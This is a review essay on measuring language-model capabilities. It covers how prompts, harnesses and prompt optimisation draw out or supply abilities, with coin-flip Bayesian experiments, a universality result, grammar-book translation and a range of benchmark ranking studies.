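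### Can behaviour show what a model is doing?

Two different processes can give the same outputs for every input. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural test can't tell such processes apart, so it can't settle whether a model understands language or only tracks which words tend to occur together. Even when two processes would give different answers to some inputs, a tester can try only a few inputs and may miss those. People also know less about how a model works than about how another person thinks, so it is harder to infer a model's process from its answers.

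Harding and Sharadin reply that the behavioural test is only one way to find the best explanation, and that researchers can also look inside the model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this for arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They identified the parts of several models that produced most of the correct answers, and found individual neurons that followed simple rules, such as activating when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. The models combined many of these rules of thumb to produce an answer, rather than using a general algorithm or a memorised table. Even a detailed look inside may therefore not give a simple answer about whether they were "really" adding.

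Millière and Rathkopf would judge the process by how general and flexible it is, not by how closely it resembles human arithmetic. That seems right for a claim about what a model can do. If rules of thumb give correct answers to unfamiliar sums, the model can add those sums. If the rules fail on longer numbers, the model should give wrong answers there. The objection matters more for a claim about understanding, since two models that give identical answers might still differ in what they understand.

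### Which changes matter to the task?

The tester has to decide which changes are relevant, and the result can depend on that choice. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the models' worse performance as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires the model to count positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which is a separate skill. If they are right, the shuffled puzzles tested counting as well as analogy.

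For some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find an irrelevant change, because almost any change to a sentence could affect its translation. For other tasks, it is unclear how much rewording is needed before a memorised answer stops being useful.

Harding and Sharadin reply that evaluators should choose the questions, the standard of success and the test for attempts before looking at the results, and should use only changes that could occur where people will use the model. For the suppliers' emails, changing the invoice date is relevant, rewriting the greeting is irrelevant, and translating the email into Finnish is excluded if every supplier writes in English. This makes clear which claim the evidence supports, though it doesn't settle what reasoning by analogy is.

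Another weakness of the behavioural test is that it treats any answer that changes with the wording as a non-attempt. Real models often change their answers when only the wording changes, even if they were working on the question and made a mistake. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a rewording changes 7 of the right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The tester would keep 63 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which raises the success rate from 70% to 86%. Testers can reduce this problem by using several rewordings and discarding an answer only when another explanation fits better. They should also report how many answers they discarded.

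### Where the model ends and the system begins

It is also unclear whether a long prompt or a set of tools is part of the conditions or makes a new system. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as conditions, including the prompt and the procedure for choosing words. They admit that this is largely a convention. As a general rule, they say that anything testers keep the same in every evaluation can count as part of the model. They add that complex software around a model may create a new model.

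*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and working environment. The harness controls what information the model receives and carries out the actions it proposes. A poor harness can keep a model from using its ability, and an elaborate one can do part of the task itself. When the researchers combined several models with four harnesses, the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model and the task. A score for one combination therefore can't show how much the model contributed.

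In an extreme case, the harness answers every question without the model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had various models write harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini answer 3,900 questions about what people believe and want. The harnesses could use prompts, ordinary code or both. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy was 48.8%. The best harness raised it to 91.2%, but code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In a harness that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote, code and rules answered every question, with 87.9% accuracy.

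That last score provides no evidence about GPT-5.4-mini, because it should be the same with any other model. Qian and colleagues found larger gains where the plain model had more room to improve, and suggest that harnesses mainly recover competence that the model has but doesn't reliably use. That may be true where the harness improved the prompt, but it can't explain correct answers that came entirely from code.

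Testers can partly address this by changing the model and its surroundings separately. If the score stays the same when a much weaker model is substituted, the surroundings probably account for most of it. If the score drops sharply, the original model contributed something, though perhaps only the ability to follow detailed instructions.

Another approach is to limit the help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability relative to a budget of work and a maximum size of input. It distinguishes what the system stores from assistance, which is a change in the input that makes a task easier without changing what is stored. By this definition, an optimised prompt that raises a score is assistance. A limit of a few hundred words would allow the prompt that gives the method for addition but not the one that lists 8,100 sums.

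The boundary between a model and its surroundings may remain a convention, but testers can still say which side of it each part is on. "GPT-5.4-mini with code by Opus 4.7 answers 88% of these questions" is accurate wherever the boundary lies, while "GPT-5.4-mini can answer 88% of these questions" is accurate only if the code counts as part of the model.

### Averages and upper bounds

Some researchers define capability without asking what an output is directed at. Balasubramanian and colleagues, for example, define it as high and stable average performance over a range of questions and prompts. They also distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. This distinction is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a capability that only an unusual prompt can bring out is latent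 but doesn't meet their condition for being present.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how far a model's average score can differ from its best. If ε(i) is the score with instruction i, and there are n instructions, then

AvgP = (1/n) Σ ε(i)

MaxP = max over i of ε(i)

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, two small models of the time, tied for first place by best score (MaxP), at 0.74. Their average scores (AvgP) were only 0.17 and 0.15. With about 240 wordings per task, each scored on 100 items, luck could add up to about 12 points to a best score, but it could not explain the 57-point gap between Falcon's best and average. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers who want to know how well a model handles different wordings, and the maximum for companies that can choose one prompt and keep it. They also combine the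 two as MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)), which gives Falcon 0.32.

A third definition comes from risk assessment. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as an upper limit on the score a model will achieve in a particular deployment. The best score so far isn't enough to establish this limit, because a user might find a better prompt.

Suppose a model averages 17% on a rhyming task across 50 ordinary prompts. An optimised prompt raises its score to 74%, and its outputs pass the behavioural test. In the planned deployment, users can also paste in a rhyming dictionary, which raises the score to 98%. If the dictionary wrongly lists "door" as a rhyme for "cat", the model copies the error, so under the conditional analysis the 98% score doesn't show an ability to find rhymes.

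| Definition | Result |
|---|---:|
| Average over ordinary prompts | 17% |
| Conditional analysis, using the best prompt found | 74% |
| Upper bound for this deployment | At least 98% |

The model can find rhymes 70% of the time according to the conditional analysis, but not according to the average definition. The conditional analysis gives no evidence that it can do so 90% of the time, but a risk assessor has to assume that the deployed model will reach that level.

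The optimised prompt also matters much more under some definitions than others. If capability is the average score, adding this prompt to the 50 ordinary ones raises it by only about one point. If capability is the upper bound, 74% only sets a minimum, and the dictionary has already raised that minimum to 98%. The conditional analysis is the only definition by which the new prompt is evidence that the model can find rhymes 74% of the time under suitable conditions. It is therefore the most useful of the three for interpreting a gain from prompt optimisation, as long as testers also report how much help the prompt gave.

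## What a prompt can draw out and what it can add

Under the conditional analysis, a model that succeeds only because its prompt spells out the method still counts as able to do the task. To find out how much of the success came from the weights, we need an account of what a prompt does to a model. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on this. One implies that a prompt can only steer a model among the kinds of text in its training data, and the other that the right prompt can make a single fixed network carry out any computation.

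### A prompt as evidence

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast number of documents. The documents come from different sources, such as cookery writers and maths textbooks, and the model predicts better if it can infer the source from the words so far. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains a prompt as extra evidence about the source, placed before the text the model has to continue.

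They make the idea precise with coins. To train a small network, they pick a coin's bias (its probability of heads) at random, generate 100 flips, and have the network predict each flip from the earlier ones, then repeat with another coin. The best possible predictor is Bayesian. It averages the predictions for every possible bias, weighting each by its probability given the flips so far. A network trained well enough makes nearly the same predictions.

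When every bias is equally likely at the start, the average has a simple form. After h heads in L flips,

P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (L + 2)

A prompt for this network is a run of flips that the experimenter supplies beforehand. Suppose the coin lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt with one head in eight flips, the network predicts heads with the correct probability, (1 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 20%. But if the next five flips happen to be heads, the prediction rises to 7/15, or 47%, because eight flips are too few to rule out other biases. A prompt with 199 heads in 998 flips also starts the prediction at 20%, but the same five heads raise it only to 20.4%. A long enough prompt can therefore keep the prediction close to 20%.

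Now suppose the task has two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and a fair draw decides which of them produces the whole sequence. The ideal predictor for this task starts at 50% and then makes up its mind quickly, since a few heads almost rule out the 0.2 coin. The network trained on coins of every bias behaves differently:

| Flips seen after the prompt | Ideal for the two-coin task | Network with no prompt | Network after a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails |
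|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 head | 68% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 80% | 75% | 53% |

The balanced prompt makes performance worse because it is strong evidence for a fair coin. No other prompt works either. After a prompt of L flips with h heads, the network's weight on a coin of bias θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᴸ⁻ʰ, which has a single peak at h/L, but the two-coin task requires two peaks with nothing between them. More flips only narrow the single peak, to a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points after 100 flips.

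This limit depends on the training. If the network had been trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins equally likely, and the network would treat the sequence as a mixture of the two.

### What happened in the coin experiments

Genewein and colleagues trained two kinds of network on coins of every bias: a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one piece at a time into a fixed-size memory. They then looked for prompts six positions long. Only 64 such prompts consist of real flips, so they tried them all, and even the best fell short of ideal predictions for the 0.2 coin. Six flips can put the first prediction at 12.5% or 25%, but not at 20%, and they leave many other coins plausible.

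They also tried soft prompts, which replace the flips with lists of numbers that no actual flip would produce. An optimiser tuned 768 numbers, 128 for each of six positions, on 256,000 sequences from the task. With a soft prompt, both networks predicted the 0.2 coin as well as possible.

On the two-coin task, soft prompts helped, but no kind of prompt reached the ideal, even with a soft prompt of 25 positions. Retraining all the weights brought both networks to the ideal, and the transformer also reached it with LoRA, which trains only a small adjustment added to the existing weights. Both networks could therefore represent the two-coin task, but prompting alone couldn't make them perform it ideally after their earlier training.

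Genewein and colleagues draw two limits on prompting from the theory. First, a prompt usually narrows the range of tasks that shape a predictor's output, so it may be unable to make the predictor cover a mixture of distinct tasks. Second, prompting is limited on substantially new tasks, which call for behaviour unlike anything the predictor learned. Predicting flips of a coin whose exact bias never came up in training wouldn't count as substantially new, because the network has learned to handle the whole range of biases. It is much harder to say what would count for a large language model, since nobody has a full description of the tasks implicit in its training text.

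In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a prompt that only draws something out. They trained networks on records of a gambling game with two machines, played at every skill level from random to expert. Each record had a short opening of eight plays, followed by 300 plays by the same player on machines with new odds. The opening contained no information about the new odds, so it could only indicate how skilled the player was. A good opening still raised the network's winnings, so the network must already have had the skilled play in its weights.

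An exhaustive search found openings that won more than the expert's, with little exploration of the two machines and a strong preference for the one that paid. The reason is easier to see with coins. Suppose a predictor has met only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and must now predict the 0.7 coin. A typical run of five flips from that coin, four heads and a tail, makes the 0.7 coin 56 times as likely as the other. Five heads make it 525 times as likely. The most effective prompt is the one that best distinguishes the task from the other tasks in the training data, and it may look unlike the task. This may partly explain why optimised prompts can be so odd. A strange or apparently empty phrase can therefore be strong evidence to a model, so reading a prompt isn't a reliable way to judge what it contributed.

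### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that there is a single transformer, of fixed size, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. This seems to leave prompting with no limits. A function is computable if some computer program can work out its value for every allowed input. The prompt for a given function works for every input, however long.

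The proof builds the transformer and the prompts. It uses an imaginary machine with two tapes of cells, each cell holding a 0 or a 1. An instruction can move one cell left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds, or halt. A program for any computable function can be written with these instructions, and the prompt lists that program's instructions. The transformer carries them out one at a time and writes down each step, so it can always work out what the tapes contain from its own text.

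A program that reverses a single bit shows how this works. Each input bit takes up two cells, first a 1 to mark the place as used and then the bit itself. The program starts at the first of the two:

1. Move one cell right.
2. If this cell holds 1, go to instruction 5.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

If instruction 3 writes 0 and instruction 5 writes 1, the same transformer returns the bit unchanged, so the prompt alone determines which of the two tasks it performs.

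Qiu and colleagues rule out memorisation as an explanation for this result, because there are infinitely many functions and the transformer has a finite number of weights. They also rule out a prompt that lists the answers, because a finite prompt can't cover infinitely many inputs. But the result depends on a transformer that they designed by hand to execute these programs, with an alphabet of only 23 symbols and arithmetic that they assume is exact. The transformer must also write out its steps, because without them transformers can't even tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s.

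Ordinary language models can come close to this. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), a single prompt got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can imitate any computer. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same for Meta's Llama 4 with a smaller system of 1,857 rules. They found the prompt through prompt optimisation, using automated trial and error with feedback on the rules the model had got wrong. At each step, the model reads two symbols from the front of a long string, writes one or two more at the end, and then moves along by one symbol, so the string serves as the computer's memory.

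Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the exercise with untrained networks, which had random weights. Such networks can't follow English instructions, so instead of using a prompt, they trained two other networks to find a way of encoding the input symbols and decoding the output symbols that made the random network obey every rule. This worked for every design they tried above a certain size. They conclude that training makes a model more programmable, meaning that a suitable prompt is easier to find, but doesn't create its power to compute.

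### Why the two results are compatible

The coin result and the universality theorem are compatible because they concern different networks. The coin result applies to particular networks that have learned to read a prompt as more flips of the same coin, and no prompt can move them beyond single coins. The universality theorem shows that there is a transformer that reads a prompt as a program. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a result of each kind for soft prompts. It constructed a transformer that prompts can steer to approximate any function in a very broad class. It also showed that, for a given single-layer transformer, there are simple sets of questions and answers that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce.

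Genewein and colleagues describe a predictor that connects the two. Suppose every training sequence begins with a program that specifies a mixture of coins, followed by flips from that mixture. The program is then evidence about the flips, and the right program can make the predictor assume a mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, or any other mixture, throughout the sequence. They call this construction artificial. Still, a language model's training text contains many instructions followed by what somebody asked for, so the model may learn to treat an instruction as strong evidence about what comes next. A user can tell a chatbot in plain English that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, but there was no way to tell the coin networks this because their only inputs were heads and tails.

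Universality is a serious problem for inferring latent ability from a successful prompt. If a model can run any program it receives, then for every computable task there is some prompt that makes it succeed. The existence of such a prompt therefore can't separate abilities the model already had from those the prompt supplied. Lewandowski and colleagues' untrained networks make this problem clearer. If latent ability required only some input that brings success, even a network with random weights would have latent abilities such as calculating payroll.

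If a network already contains every possible function, a prompt that selects one of them supplies as much information as a prompt that states the function's output for every input. In the transformer that Wang, Chauhan and colleagues constructed, each prompt acts as an index number for one of the functions built into it. Suppose the functions take one of ten inputs and return one of ten outputs. There are 10¹⁰ such functions, so an index number needs ten digits, as many as it takes to write down the output for each of the ten inputs.

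### Trying the old prompt many times

A more useful question is how often the model succeeded before the prompt changed. Suppose it answers a certain question correctly on a fraction p of its tries with the old prompt. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model answers a question correctly on 5% of tries, it has a 96% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 tries. If the model then gets it right on nine tries out of ten with a new prompt, the prompt has probably raised the odds of something the model already did occasionally. If all 64 tries with the old prompt fail, the new prompt is more likely to have added something.

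Researchers developed this test mostly to study training. They disagree about whether rewarding a model for correct answers gives it new abilities or makes existing ones more frequent, and counting successes over many tries is one way to find out. Wang and colleagues, in their work on cut-offs for solvable problems, apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results. They need to separate the questions because a model can average 5% per try in different ways. If it succeeds on 5% of its tries at every question, 64 tries will solve about 96% of the questions. The score will stay at 5% with more tries if the model always solves one question in twenty and never solves the rest.

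Guessing can make the test unreliable. On a question with four options, a program that picks at random has a 25% chance of being right on each try and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. The tester should therefore compare the number of right answers with what chance would produce. In 64 tries, a random guesser gets 16 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so 40 right answers would be far more than luck would plausibly produce. The tester should also shuffle the options between tries, because a model that always picks C would otherwise be right every time on a question whose answer is C.

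Open questions are safer, though some have fewer plausible answers than they seem to. The supplier's date of 04/05/2026 has only two sensible readings. If the model picks the right one on 10% of its tries with the old prompt, 64 tries will almost certainly include a success, even though the model has no way to tell which reading the supplier uses.

Failures can mislead too. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, there is a 73% chance that 128 tries will all fail. The tester would need about 1,230 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, and might do better to test the steps separately. The grader also has to accept right answers whatever their format. Repeated success on open questions is therefore fairly good evidence that an ability was already there, while repeated failure is weaker evidence that it wasn't.

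### Facts that the model lacks

Some prompts supply knowledge that the model lacks. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, call this provision and distinguish it from elicitation. They built an optimiser for provision because the usual methods gained little on specialised questions. It uses reflective rewriting, in which a large model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the facts that a smaller model lacked into the prompt as notes under headings.

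On a test of medical codes, the notes raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 28.3% to 51.7%. For a question about the procedure code 03190Z, a rival optimiser's prompt contained advice to analyse the code's prefixes and suffixes, which didn't help. The new prompt included the convention that the ending 0Z means the procedure used no device.

All the scores on this test are multiples of one sixtieth, so it probably had only 60 questions, and the model gained 14 of them. Other ways of supplying information had a similar effect. When the researchers added pages from a web search or similar questions from the training set to the input, the model scored 46.7%. Useful information seems to matter more here than the particular optimiser. But it has to be the right information, because a short summary of key points from ten training questions lowered the score to 21.7%.

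These results don't prove that the weights lacked all the added facts, since Llama may have known some of the conventions and failed to apply them. Asking it directly and repeatedly what the ending 0Z means, without giving options, would help to settle that. Another check would be to plant a false convention in the prompt, like the false total in the list of sums. Xu and colleagues' optimiser produced some false notes by accident. An audit judged 92.5% of its facts faithful, and one prompt listed a dental sealer under the wrong chemical family until a later round corrected it. If an answer repeats such an error, its content almost certainly came from the prompt.

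Even with a true note, the model has to find the ending in the code, connect it with the note and rule out the other answers. It relied on reading and reasoning abilities already in its weights to use the convention that the prompt supplied.

### A full algorithm

A prompt that contains a complete algorithm is harder to classify. In the universality proof, the prompt clearly adds everything specific to the task, because Qiu and colleagues built the transformer only to execute programs. But with a trained model, the earlier prompt for two-digit addition may teach the model how to carry or only remind it.

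An experimenter could test whether a model executes an addition prompt or uses it as a reminder by changing the algorithm. Suppose the prompt tells the model to carry 2 instead of 1 whenever a column comes to 10 or more. A model that executes the prompt will give the wrong sums that the altered rule produces, while one that uses it as a reminder will tend to revert to ordinary addition. If the model handles the invented rule as accurately as the real one, then it can follow a procedure it is unlikely to have practised, and its success with the real rule needn't show any prior knowledge of addition. If it does much better with the real rule, its weights were contributing more than the ability to follow instructions.

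Following a long procedure without mistakes is itself an ability. Llama 4 had to apply 1,857 rules, most of which turn two arbitrary symbols into a third, and a weaker model might fail given the same prompt. Such a prompt draws out the model's general ability to execute instructions and adds a new competence, the ability to perform that particular computation.

### Translating from a grammar book

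Kalamang is a newly documented language that barely appears in the text language models learn from, but it has a grammar book of about 500 pages. In a test called *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put the book into the prompt and reported that models could translate between Kalamang and English. The models' weights held little or no Kalamang, so this looks like a clear case of a prompt adding an ability. It also suggested that a model can learn a language from a linguist's explanations.

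Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, took the book apart to see which pages did the work. They separated its translated sentences and word pairs, less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations of the grammar. They then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of the time, and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches a reference translation in its words and sequences of letters:

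| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |

Adding the book's explanations to its translated sentences did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the sentences alone, but nearly all of that lead disappeared when the researchers laid the sentences out neatly with a note on each word. Across all the prompts tested, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. A prompt with five relevant sentences for each word to be translated scored 38.9 points into Kalamang and was less than a hundredth as long as the book.

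A small translation model, retrained for about an hour on the book's sentences alone, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost as high as Gemini given the whole book. This supports the view that the useful content was in the sentences, because the small model was never given the explanations.

So the prompt mainly added vocabulary and patterns to copy. Gemini already had fluent English and a general ability to work out correspondences between sentences. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that it could use grammatical explanations to translate better. Grammar helped more on other tasks. When the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, it did best with the translated sentences plus a list of the language's features, such as its word order. These experiments can't rule out that a stronger model would get more out of the explanations.

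The same kind of prompt had almost no effect on Gemini's translation into Nepali, a language that was in its training data. Gemini scored 42.5 without any help and 42.6 with a whole grammar book in the prompt. A translated sentence may therefore add knowledge in one language and be redundant in another, because what a prompt adds depends on the model's weights as well as the prompt's text.

### Is the difference a matter of degree?

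The Bayesian account suggests that elicitation and supply differ only in degree, because every prompt shifts probability towards some continuations and away from others. A prompt that raises the chance of a right answer from 5% to 90% multiplies the odds by 171, which is a little over seven doublings. Raising it from one in a billion to 90% takes about 33 doublings. The first looks like elicitation and the second like supply, but there is no obvious point where one becomes the other.

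Lewandowski and colleagues' idea of programmability also suggests a scale for abilities, based on how hard it is to find an input that brings them out. A trained model and a random network can both run any program, but they differ in how hard it is to find an input that makes them do it. Abilities that almost any sensible request brings out would be at one end of the scale, and abilities that need a code fitted to every rule of the task would be at the other.

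But the theory does set one sharp limit. Evidence can raise even a tiny probability, but not a probability of zero, so a predictor that gives a task no chance at all will never infer it from a prompt. This limit is of little practical use with language models, because their final calculation gives every possible piece of text at least a tiny probability.

A better objection is that two prompts can sit at the same point on the scale and do quite different things. Suppose a calculation has nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it succeeds once in a billion tries. A reminder to write out and check every step raises each to 99%, and the whole calculation now succeeds 91% of the time. Now suppose the task is to give a customer's nine-digit account number, which the model has never seen. A blind guess also succeeds once in a billion tries, and a prompt that states the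 number might raise this to 91% as well. Both prompts change the odds by the same amount, but only the second gives the model any information about the answer.

Replacing part of each prompt shows the difference. If the prompt states another account number, the model gives that number instead, but rewording the reminder to check each step should not change the result of the calculation, and several other reminders would probably work as well. The reminder may also help with the next calculation, while the account number is no use for the next customer.

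A whole prompt can both draw out what a model knows and add what it doesn't, and one prompt can add more than another. A single line is usually easier to classify, because it often does only one or the other. Where the answer is unclear, repeated sampling can measure how often the model recalls the information without the line. If a model recalls unaided that a gross is 144 on 30% of its tries, the line "a gross is 144" partly reminds it and partly informs it, and a tester can report the 30% alongside the gain.

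## Where measured gains come from

A better prompt can raise a score only if the model is making mistakes that a prompt can fix. The gap between a model's present score and the best score it could reach is its headroom. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, divide headroom into three types, according to the cause of the remaining mistakes:

| Type of headroom | Why answers are wrong | What they recommend |
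|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The model misreads the instructions or uses the wrong format | A better prompt |
| Knowledge | The weights lack a fact or an ability | A stronger model, more training, or a way to look things up |
| Physical | A length limit cuts off the input or the reply | A stronger model, more training, or a way to look things up |

In models from 2024 and early 2025, a large part of the headroom came from mistakes the models made because they answered without working through the problem, although they could have. The argument that prompt optimisation works only on protocol headroom leaves out these mistakes.

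### The effect of asking for reasoning

Aali and colleagues gave six models seven tests from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. The tests cover general reasoning, graduate-level science, school maths and four medical tasks. HELM's usual prompt doesn't ask for any working. The researchers compared it with four alternatives, and the scores below are averages over all the models and tests:

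| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---:|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% |
| DSPy's layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Reasoning, plus an automatic search for a better prompt | 66.3% |

The last row averages two searches, one for demonstrations alone and one with MIPROv2. Asking for reasoning accounts for 4.8 of the 5.8 points gained, and the searches account for 0.1.

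Researchers removed the reasoning step from optimised prompts for MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patients' notes, and left the instructions and demonstrations unchanged. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, averaged 21.7% with the reasoning step and 8.7% without it. GPT-4o averaged 26.8% with it and 19.9% without it.

OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only model that reasoned by default, gained nothing from the request to reason. It averaged 73.2% with DSPy's layout alone and 72.7% with the request added. Most newer models also reason by default, so they may not get the largest gain in the table.

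The layout had little effect on average, but it caused large changes in both directions for individual models. On GPQA, the science test, moving the same instruction into DSPy's layout raised o3 Mini's score from 57.6% to 66.6% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 40.4% to 55.8%. On GSM8K, it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 84.0% to 77.3%. Changing the layout adds no scientific or arithmetic content, so these differences probably reflect how the models interpreted the prompt or how the grader interpreted their answers.

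In some cases, the searches also did better than the average suggests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with a request for reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt and 68.5% with the plain request. That search had only 35 validation items, so selection bias may explain the poor choice. Aali and colleagues ran each search only once, so their results don't show how often a search would choose a worse prompt.

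### Changes in the rankings

When Aali and colleagues gave each model the prompt that suited it best, the ranking changed on five of the seven tests. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini scored 34.0% with HELM's prompt and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With their best prompts, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%. Claude's small lead could easily be chance, and the researchers picked each best prompt by its test score, which favours lucky prompts. But luck can't plausibly explain the loss of a 13-point gap. A likelier explanation is that o3 Mini was reasoning under HELM's prompt and Claude wasn't.

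The overall ranking was much more stable. Ranked by average score over the seven tests, the six models came in the same order under all five prompting methods, from o3 Mini at the top to Qwen3 4B at the bottom.

Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, found larger changes. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they kept confidential, on three public tasks and five from SAP's own business. TextGrad optimised the instructions for each model separately. To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's τ, which without ties is

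τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order and D is the number that swap. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average over the eight tasks was 0.23, which means that only about six of the ten pairs kept their order. When a second optimiser also chose demonstrations, the average over the three public tasks was 0.36. By the same measure, the rankings in the HELM experiment had a τ of 0.33 on GSM8K and 0.60 on MMLU-Pro.

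These values exaggerate the effect of the prompts, because rankings also change by chance. On GSM8K, the five SAP models started within 13 questions of each other on a test of 300. Models that close could easily swap places on a new set of questions even if their prompts stayed the same. Some of the business tests were even smaller, with 61 and 74 items. Each model also had only one prompt search, so some of the changes may be due to luck in that search.

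The data also contain two errors. Most of the scores printed for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, are copies of the GSM8K scores. The 56 test items for the task of turning users' requests into database queries include the ones used in the search. Leaving out both tasks gives an average τ of 0.25, so these errors don't explain the weak correlation.

Some of the changes were too large to be noise. On a task that extracts data from delivery notes, one model's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. A company choosing by the first score would have rejected a model that ended up only a few points behind the best.

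### Right answers in the wrong format

Sadjoli and colleagues give an example of how a prompt can raise a score without improving the model's reasoning. On a GSM8K question about planting and felling trees, one model correctly calculated the answer, 91, but ended by saying that 91 trees were left after 10 years. The grader took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, which allowed the grader to find 91.

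Prompt optimisation raised the model's GSM8K score from 81.3% to 93.0%. Demonstrations chosen at random raised it almost as much, to 92.0%. This suggests that the model mainly needed to see how to lay out an answer, although the demonstrations may also have helped its reasoning.

Another model scored 66.4% on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, while the other four models scored at least 95%. Its score rose to 96.8% with optimised instructions and to 97.4% with random demonstrations. The grader accepted only a letter after the word "Answer:", so most of this 30-point gain probably came from formatting answers correctly.

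In the database task, a model surrounded its structured answer with explanations, so the grading program couldn't parse the reply and gave it zero. With the optimised prompt, the model returned only the structured answer and scored 60% on that item. Fixing the format revealed the remaining mistakes, which were unrelated to the explanations.

Yang and Li assert that prompts can use up protocol headroom but don't test this separately, so these examples are better evidence for the claim.

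### Missing knowledge and cut-off replies

Yang and Li tested the other two types of headroom. They used OpenAI's gpt-6 and Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, which reason before answering, and compared GEPA with several other ways of improving a prompt. In most of their experiments, each search had five items to learn from, eight for validation and 20 for the final test.

One experiment created room for improvement by limiting each reply to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15 out of 1, and none of the six methods tested improved it. A prompt can't make an answer fit if it needs more tokens than the limit allows. But a prompt might help when the answer would fit and the model is using up the tokens on explanation, so the result may not hold for every length limit.

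The test of knowledge headroom used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Each of the six methods produced only two or three correct answers to 30 test questions. GEPA had added specialist rules to its prompt, including conventions for writing chemical structures as text, but these didn't help with the new questions. With so few correct answers, the test could have missed even a doubling of the true score. A second round with 100 questions also found no significant gain.

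On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, five methods scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA rejected all 28 of its rewrites. The full set has 198 questions, so the search had at most eight to learn from. It had little chance of finding facts that would help with the other 190, which cover physics, chemistry and biology.

Whether a prompt can make up for missing knowledge depends on how often the same facts come up. Xu, Zhang and Liu's notes on medical codes nearly doubled a small model's score on a test where a single convention could help with many questions. In a broad exam, almost every question needs a different fact, and a prompt written in advance can't include them all. Yang and Li's conclusion that prompt optimisation can't make up for missing knowledge is therefore too strong.

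### Rules copied from the grader

The largest gain in Yang and Li's experiments was on a financial analysis task, where GEPA raised gpt-6's score from 0.704 to 0.844. (One passage gives the new score as 0.891, but 0.844 matches the gain they report and their detailed account of the prompt.) The same method raised qwen3.8-flash's score by only 0.002.

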